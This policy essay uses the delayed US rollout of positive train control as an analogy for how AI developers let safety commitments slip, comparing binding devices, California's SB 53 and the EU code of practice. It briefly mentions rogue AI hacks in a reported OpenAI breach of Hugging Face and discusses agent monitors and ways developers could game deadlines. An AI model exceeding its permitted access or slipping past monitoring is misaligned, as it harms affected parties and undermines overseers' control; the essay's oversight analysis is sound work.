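Positive train control, or PTC, stops a train automatically if the driver is going too fast or is about to cause certain kinds of collision. According to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the first accident the agency investigated that such technology would have prevented happened in 1969. The accident that led Congress to act came in September 2008, when a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that text messages had distracted the commuter train's driver. The following month, Congress required railways to install PTC by the end of 2015 on lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous toxic materials, according to the NTSB chairman's *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (Sumwalt, 2018).

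Delays in positive train control were visible long before the deadline. GAO found in 2013 that only one of four major freight railways expected to meet it. By September 2015, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control*, 20 of 29 railways expected to finish one to five years late, and three more had no estimate.

The railways faced real expense and technical difficulty, but neither was a reason to think that trains were safer than Congress had believed in 2008. Their trade association's president, Ed Hamberger, told Progressive Railroading that the technology was extremely complex, that railways needed more time to install and test it safely, and that the 2015 date had never been realistic. The industry also cited the expense, CNN (2019) reports. Trains often run on other companies' tracks, so each railway's equipment had to work with its neighbours', and a railway that finished early could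 still depend on one that hadn't. Rushing a braking system into service might also have created new dangers.

In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a 50-mile-an-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour and derailed, killing eight people. The crash stalled attempts in Congress to extend the deadline, but railways warned that without an extension they would probably have to stop traffic on major routes, according to Metro Magazine. Congress was not prepared to accept that disruption, and in October it moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed railways that met certain criteria to ask for two more years.

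Sumwalt told Congress in September 2018 that PTC could have prevented 22 accidents that had killed 29 people and injured more than 500 since the 2008 law. At least 15 of the 29 died before the original deadline, during the seven years Congress had originally allowed. At least five died after it, including three near DuPont, Washington, when a train took a 30-mile-an-hour curve at 78. A long first deadline can therefore do more harm than a later extension, even though nobody has broken a promise.

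The other two deaths were near Cayce, South Carolina, where the upgrade work had weakened the existing protection. The signals were out of service, partly to prepare for PTC, so dispatchers were directing trains without them. A passenger train ran through a switch that was still set for a siding and hit a parked freight train. The NTSB urged the railway regulator to order trains to approach such switches slowly, but the regulator only drafted voluntary advice. AI developers should likewise restrict an agent if they have to take the old monitor offline to install the new one.

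In 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration still considered eight railways at risk of missing the final deadline, according to GAO. On 29 December, two days before the deadline, the agency announced that PTC was running on all 57,536 required route miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). The conditions on the second extension may have helped, though the railways also had much less left to do by then. The required miles were only about 40% of the national network, and the agency had approved exceptions for some main lines that carried passengers.

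### Making an upgrade plan binding

Each of the devices below raises the cost of breaking a promise, but each has its own cost and its own loophole.

| Device | What it does | Cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Restricts the system automatically after a set day | May interrupt safe and useful work | Renew by habit, or release a token upgrade on the day |
| Limits tied to milestones | Let use grow only when the upgrade passes a test | Slower growth and fewer lessons from use | Choose easy tests, or fit more work into each session |
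| Reserved staff or money | Keeps the team on the upgrade until it is finished | Fewer people free for a more urgent danger | Assign beginners, or relabel other work |
| Outside approval of extensions | Gives the decision to someone with no stake in the product | Takes time and reveals confidential details | Ask so late that a refusal would cause chaos |
| Public record | Lets customers and critics see a missed promise | May help attackers and encourage timid goals | Set goals too vague to fail |
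| Legal duty | Lets a regulator or court punish a breach | Expensive to comply with, especially for smaller firms | Rewrite the promise before breaking it |

An expiry date works best when the restriction takes effect automatically, as with aviation's time limits on repairs. The company should also define the finished upgrade in January to rule out a token one. It might require the new monitor to flag 90% of planted multi-step harm in cases its builders have never seen.

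Milestone limits give a company that wants to expand its agent's use a reason to finish the stronger safeguard. The company could hold the agent at 330 sessions a week until a prototype passes its first test, then allow 500, and remove the limit only when the full monitor is running. The limit should count actions as well as sessions, or engineers will give the agent longer jobs.

It is harder to check whether a developer has reserved staff. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories of the EU's code of practice for AI commit to giving "appropriate resources" to the people who manage serious risks. But a developer can defend almost any amount as appropriate. A named team with a fixed number of full-time engineers would be easier for an outsider to verify.

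An outside approver needs enough time to refuse an extension. The railways' warning worked because Congress had little time to find an alternative to shutting down major routes. The imagined company could require managers to request any extension by the end of February and include a tested plan for working without the agent in April. If the approver hasn't answered by 31 March, the agent should stop.

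Publicity alone is a weak way to hold companies to their promises. GAO warned Congress more than two years ahead that the railways would be late, and most railways still missed the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that many AI promises are too vague for a public record to expose a breach.

The best time to adopt any of these devices is before launch, when the developer still needs somebody's agreement. The same is true of the FDA's confirmatory drug trials.

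### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

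Under SB 53, a company that misses its framework's deadline for a new monitor could therefore face a penalty, but moving the deadline in advance requires only a published justification. The justification doesn't have to involve new evidence about risk, so cost might be enough. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification" either, and a company could dismiss an important change as too minor to announce. Even for the smallest of these companies, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, although several violations could add up.

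A draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditors time to grow. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

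California's attorney general sued OpenAI over that breach in November 2026, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and binding court orders. The allegations remain unproven. If the state wins, the orders will probably matter more than the fines. Developers may respond to the suit by promising less in public, which would make slippage harder to detect.

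The EU's approach comes closer to requiring an explanation when a promise changes. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to explain in a changelog how and why they updated their framework for managing severe risks, and to give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted update within five business days. At least once a year, they must also assess whether they have followed the framework, record each failure and its reasons, and plan remedies if more failures are likely. They must estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, which should make it harder to claim that a trigger came as a surprise.

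The code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a developer has complied with the EU's AI Act. Developers write the assessments themselves, and they can put a weaker framework into effect without the AI Office's approval. The Act allows stronger action. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could demand information, gain access to models or order recalls. A recall would hurt a developer far more than a $1 million penalty, which may make regulators reluctant to order one.

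*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims, an approach that has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But a regulator that checks a company only against its latest promise won't catch slippage written into a new version. Lawmakers could fix much of this by requiring developers to announce any weakening 30 days *before* it takes effect and to state what they have learned about the risk. Developers should remain free to strengthen a safeguard immediately.

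Stricter rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead. In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, a year after lobbying against the bill. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. Having to give notice when it weakens a promise would be a small burden for a new company, since it could reuse the explanation it already has to publish. Compulsory yearly audits would cost much more, and there may be a better case for limiting those to the largest developers.
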